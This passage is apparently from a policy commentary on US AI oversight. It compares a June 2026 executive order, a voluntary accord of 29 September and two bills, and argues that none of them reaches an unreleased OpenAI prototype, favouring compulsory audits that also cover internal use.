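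According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the administration's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily provide access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release. It has the same gap as the bills, because it is tied to release and OpenAI never planned to release its prototype. The administration's voluntary accord of 29 September suits this kind of incident better, at least on paper, because an auditor who examines how a company runs its tests doesn't have to wait for a release.

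The accord's weakness is enforcement. The White House called the pledge "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. A company leading the AI race and under pressure from investors has a strong reason to do that when auditors tell it to halt an important test. A modest law could make the same audits compulsory and apply them to internal use, which would fill the main gap in the two bills without requiring a license for every model.
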